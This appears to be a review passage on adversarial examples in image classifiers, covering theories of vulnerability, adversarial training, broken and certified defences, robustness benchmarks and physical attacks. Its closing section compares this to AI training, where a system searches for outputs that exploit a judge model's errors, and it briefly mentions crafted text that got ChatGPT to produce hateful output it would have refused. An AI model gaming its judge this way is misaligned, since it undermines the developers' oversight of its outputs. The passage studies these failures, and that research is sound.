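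The score relies on the assumption that anything that affects several networks must be a feature of the data. Crawford's team found some independent support for this assumption. When they applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, 85.7% of the examples built not to transfer returned to their correct label, while 95.1% of the standard examples kept the wrong label.

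### Overlapping features

None of this describes how a network stores its features. If it represents each one as a direction in a layer, then a layer of 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents 100 features there must let some of the directions overlap, which is superposition. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ the strength of that feature in an image. Reading feature j off the activation vector gives

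vⱼ · φ(x) = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small for ordinary images, in which few features are present at once, but an attacker can change many features at once. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each adds 0.005 to the reading, so together they add 0.5. Raising feature j itself by 0.05 would add just 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

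Superposition would also connect the 2013 paper's two findings. When a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to mixtures of features, which makes them harder to interpret.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, known as adversarial training, reduced superposition (representing more features than there are units).

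For real images, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier. They could not control superposition in this network or measure it directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt activations better for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer dimensions would probably also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap. At most, the experiment shows that making a network robust reduces superposition. It does not test whether reducing superposition would make a network robust.

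Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could compute the right answer even after an attack had changed the input. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the network must pass it through a narrow layer and then name the class with the largest total. Attacks succeeded when the layer had fewer units than classes, which made the classes' representations overlap, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from this overlap. None of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the layer had as many units as classes.

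More surprisingly, how often attacks transferred between networks depended on how the classes were related in the data. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, separately trained networks arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged the features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

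Stevinson's team then added a narrow layer just before the labels in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, and trained them on CIFAR-10. With 2 units in that layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 units, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The 2-unit network was also much less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the 10-unit one. The team concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

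A follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026), links superposition to fragile features. Elimadi trained Gorton and Lewis's toy network on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training made it drop none at two of those levels. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by leaving fewer features to store. However, the weak features were fragile only in that they were 30 times smaller than the strong ones, and the task had no labels for them to predict. It is unknown whether a photograph classifier also drops its fragile features under adversarial training.

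### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. To sample them, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how widely the samples spread, using the participation ratio:

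(Σλ)² ÷ Σλ²

The λs are the variances of the samples along their main directions of variation. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and D if it is spread equally over D directions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The paper's main comparison is 3,060 against 20, but the 20 comes from a different method, based on distances between neighbouring samples. That method gives a figure of at least 500 for the network.

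The proposed link to adversarial examples is that a class that spreads in nearly every direction must come close to every image. In a toy model, the class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and its expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. That is still a length of about 7, while a standard attack that changes each number by up to 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7. So the toy model gets the trend right but does not by itself explain why such small changes are enough.

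They tested the idea on 18 networks that differed in robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack. More robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, which were further from random starting points. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples were recognisable as animals only in a few of the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

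Natural photographs underrepresent the range of images people would accept as a cat, which also includes drawings, strange colours, and photographs with a little noise on every pixel. Independent noise moves an image in all 3,072 dimensions, so strictly speaking, the set of images people call cats has full dimension too. So does the set that each of the 18 networks calls cats with more than 90% confidence, because the networks are continuous functions and any image close enough to one in the set also exceeds 90%. The participation ratios therefore compare the spread of two samples collected in very different ways.

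The sampling method probably also produces part of the result. Random noise spreads in every direction, so if a short move from the noise is enough to reach a class, the sample will still be mostly noise and have a high ratio. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, had about the same dimension for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". People and ordinary networks do still differ, since the networks confidently classify what looks like static as cats, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

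### Where the theories disagree

Most of these theories can be true together. A network could learn fragile features because they are predictive, store them in overlapping directions, and combine them almost linearly, so that the effects of many small changes add up. Its classes would then probably spread widely through image space. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most, and some experiments offer evidence on that question.

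Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better when they take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, than when they take one large step along the gradient sign. The two would work equally well if the loss were truly linear, so its nonlinearity affects how well an attack works.

If fragile features in the data are the main cause, changing the data should help. Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attacks of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on normal images. At 8/255 it got 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network got 61.6%. Crawford's team found that the network had learned fragile features again from the modified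 images, so the data alone did not determine which features it used.

The superposition and fragile-feature theories differ on when attacks should transfer between networks. If sharing features were enough, attacks should have transferred between all of Stevinson's toy networks, which relied on the same features. They transferred reliably only when the networks also arranged those features in the same way. A network with room for all its features should resist attacks if superposition is the main cause of the vulnerability, but remain vulnerable if the features themselves are fragile. Attacks succeeded on the transformer with 10 units, but this is only weak evidence for fragile features because its earlier layers may still have had superposition. A proper test would require removing superposition from a whole image classifier, which nobody has managed.

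The dimension theory also lacks a decisive test. Nobody trained the 18 networks to have low-dimensional classes, so their training could have separately caused both their robustness and their lower dimension. Lowering the dimension directly, without adversarial training, would show whether this makes networks more robust.

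## Trials of defences and attacks on systems in use

In the 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem by training a network on its own adversarial examples. They kept a pool of altered MNIST digits, regularly replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training set. Their network, with two middle layers of 100 units, misclassified less than 1.2% of the test digits. According to the paper, a network of this size gets 1.6% wrong with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The method helped only when they also altered the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on those altered outputs.

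All these error rates are for unaltered digits. The paper does not report how the new network did under attack, so the experiment did not measure resistance. The gain in accuracy over dropout was also small, about ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

### Training against the worst case

The original search for adversarial examples was too slow for large-scale training. The fast gradient sign method made them cheap enough to generate afresh at every step, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to minimise

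½ · J(x) + ½ · J(x + ε · sign(∇J(x)))

where J is the loss for the correct label. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this cut a maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of up to the same size per pixel did almost nothing, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise. But Goodfellow's team measured the improvement with the same one-step attack that they had used in training, and a stronger attack might have done better.

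Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against the worst perturbation they could find. They wrote the goal as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over allowed r of L(θ, x + r, y)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The attacker chooses the perturbation in the inner maximum, and the trainer chooses the weights in the outer minimum. If the trainer could compute the inner maximum exactly and it were small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation could make the network misclassify that image.

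Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so Mądry's team approximated it with projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π brings back any pixel that has moved further than the limit ε. To check whether the search missed much worse perturbations, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, which suggests that a gradient search won't easily find anything much worse, though something worse may still exist.

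On CIFAR-10, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With changes of up to 8 grey levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Networks they trained only on one-step examples of this size learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to the stronger attack.

### Why many defences failed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, much as the flat outputs of small networks had done in Biggio's work on PDF files. The adversarial examples still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye's team got past six of the seven defences completely and the seventh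 partly. Mądry's adversarial training, which was also among the nine, held up.

Suppose a defence uses a function g to round each pixel to one of a few levels before a classifier f sees the image. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope of f(g(x)) is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack makes no progress. But because g(x) is close to x, the attacker can run g as usual and treat its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. This is an adaptive attack, one designed around the details of a particular defence. A trial without one shows only that existing attacks fail. Athalye and his co-authors point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

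Researchers were still making this mistake six years later. Sabre, a defence that filters images before passing them to a classifier, was published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Its designers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found that their test code treated the filter's slope as 1, although the filter's actual slope was usable. This substitution helps attacks defeat other defences, but it weakened the attack on Sabre. When Carlini changed one line of code, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

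The designers then added a rounding step that the original paper had not described. They used a smooth approximation of rounding to give attacks a gradient to follow, but that gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini broke this version of the defence on CIFAR-10, and then two more versions. To break the last one, he only had to reverse the direction of the attack's steps.

In a 2024 blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini points out a warning sign in Sabre's original results, which supposedly showed an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. That is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier can then get more than about 10% right. The designers replied that this limit is sound in theory but that a given attack might not find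 those perturbations. This is a weak defence of the trial, because attacks that miss a perturbation anyone can write down will probably miss less obvious ones too.

Croce and Hein (2020) had already tried to make testing depend less on each designer's choices. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that shorten their steps when progress stalls. Another searches for the nearest misclassified point, and the last uses no gradients.

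They also fixed a subtler problem. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 never changes its answer, but it pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. One of the attacks therefore maximises a different loss:

−(score of correct label − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

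They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it isn't sufficient, since Sabre's designers had used it and the defence was still broken. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper limit, because someone may later find a better attack.

### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label of a particular image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) divides them into three families, including relaxation-based methods and Lipschitz networks. Relaxation-based methods calculate a range that contains every output the network could give for an allowed perturbation. Lipschitz networks are designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, which makes the margin bound large enough to be useful.

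Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, where p is more than ½, no perturbation shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that cuts off the lowest share p of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is about 0.58. In practice p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

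The guarantees cover only small perturbations. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks with up to billions of weights, which beat earlier ones on nearly every measure. The exception is CIFAR-10 with perturbations of length 108/255, or about 0.42, where a 2022 network called AOL still has the best result. AOL has a certificate for 49.0% of the test images, and its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. The usual attack limit of 8 grey levels per number allows perturbations about four times as long.

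More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, cites a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% on CIFAR-10.

### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers that uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category, with accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

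| Images and attack limit | Models | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 98 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 87.28 | 95.51 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 38 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 30 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

Seven years after Mądry's 45.8%, the best model still got a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong under attack. It also made almost 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary model. Adversarial training doesn't account for all of that difference. On unaltered images, the 98 models in the first row scored an average of 12.0 points below the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

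The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. *Lipschitz Thinking*, from October 2026, still gives 74% as the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so progress on this test seems to have nearly stopped.

The 74% model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

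loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the part that remains however large N and D become. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with about 10²¹ for their best model. Nobody has observed the plateau, which is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude of computation.

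To test whether people could do better, three members of Bartoldson's team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered test images that the team's network had got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly matched their original labels. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

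Some of the remaining errors therefore come from the benchmark itself, since an allowed perturbation can make a small, blurry horse look like another animal. Such invalid images account for only part of the gap between the network and people. Without them, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%. These estimates are rough because there were only three human raters, all from the research team.

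### Demonstrations and real attackers

A perturbation calculated for one digital image may stop working when someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. In 2017 Athalye and others got around this with a 3D-printed turtle that a standard photograph classifier labelled as a rifle from most viewpoints. They had optimised the pattern on its surface over many simulated views, maximising

average over t of log P("rifle" | t(x))

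where t is a random change of angle, distance or lighting. Athalye and his co-authors later used the same averaging against defences that randomly transform their inputs.

The turtle showed that adversarial examples can work in the physical world. However, the researchers picked the classifier, had full access to it and weren't attacking a system that anyone relied on. The same is true of the altered stop signs mentioned in Carlini's blog post, which researchers designed so that a self-driving car would classify them as speed limit signs. We can't tell from either case how often real attackers use such methods.

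Spammers were breaking up suspicious words to get past filters long before 2013, and their spam works even though readers can see the changes. The main objection to the focus on invisible perturbations is that real attackers rarely need them. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter needs people to recognise the picture, but can still add a border, a pattern or a strange colour. A model's robust accuracy for changes of up to 8 grey levels is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand an attacker who ignores that limit.

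Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested people and classifiers on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. Six people still got more than 93% right at every pattern strength, while several classifiers did much worse even with the faintest pattern. A network trained on such patterns handled new shapes but not new colours.

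They also tested 36 image models on a wider range of mostly visible changes, without using the models' gradients. The best model, DINOv2-G, switched from a right answer to a wrong one 10.3% of the time. On average, vulnerability was about 13 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size, so scale seems to help more against these changes than it has against worst-case perturbations.

Language models are also vulnerable to crafted inputs. Carlini mentions text that made ChatGPT produce hateful output it would otherwise have refused. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research showing that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

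### The argument from image classifiers to AI safety

The 2013 paper's results are relevant to a common way of training AI systems, though the paper doesn't discuss AI safety. People can't check every output of a system in training, so developers often train a second model to score the outputs. They then adjust the first system until its outputs score highly.

Write the judge's score for an output y as

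J(y) = V(y) + e(y)

where V(y) is how good the output really is and e(y) is the judge's error. Checking the judge on ordinary outputs shows whether e(y) is usually small. But training looks for outputs with a high J(y), which can come from a high V(y) or from a large error in the output's favour. The harder the search, the more likely it is to find the errors.

Suppose one in every million outputs is bad but gets top marks from the judge. A check of 10,000 typical outputs would miss the problem 99% of the time, while a search through 10 million would find about ten such outputs. Szegedy's digit classifiers had the same weakness, as they coped with random noise but failed on smaller changes found by deliberate search.

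Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment". People know what they want from an image classifier, and it is much simpler than a system that must follow human intentions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make even a classifier work on all inputs after more than a decade, they may well fail at the harder problem too.

Robustness to small changes might not be enough to make classifiers categorize images as people do, either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took pairs of adversarially trained classifiers and searched for images that one confidently put in class A and the other in class B, varying the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these images. The majority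 choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% to 51.3% for the four classifiers.

The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed and exactly one matched each person's choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So classifiers that resist small perturbations still separate categories differently from people, and a search can find images that classifiers and people label differently.

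The analogy also has limits. An adversarial image is hard to catch because it looks normal to people, but a bad output that gets a high score from a judge might be obviously bad to anyone who reads it. Developers could then add that output to the judge's training data. This would be a form of adversarial training, which has reduced the problem for images but not eliminated it.

A system in training also usually gets only the judge's scores, not its gradient. This makes the search harder, but Reznik's team found their images without gradients too.

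A deeper difference is that a classifier has no goals. An AI system could recognise everything as people do and still pursue something its developers never intended. Research on image perturbations is of little use for understanding that kind of failure, but it is more relevant to whether a judge would notice it.

Developers could also use several judges, since an output that exploits the quirks of one may not fool the others. Crawford's results suggest that this would work best against very small changes, but training does not limit how much a system's outputs can change.
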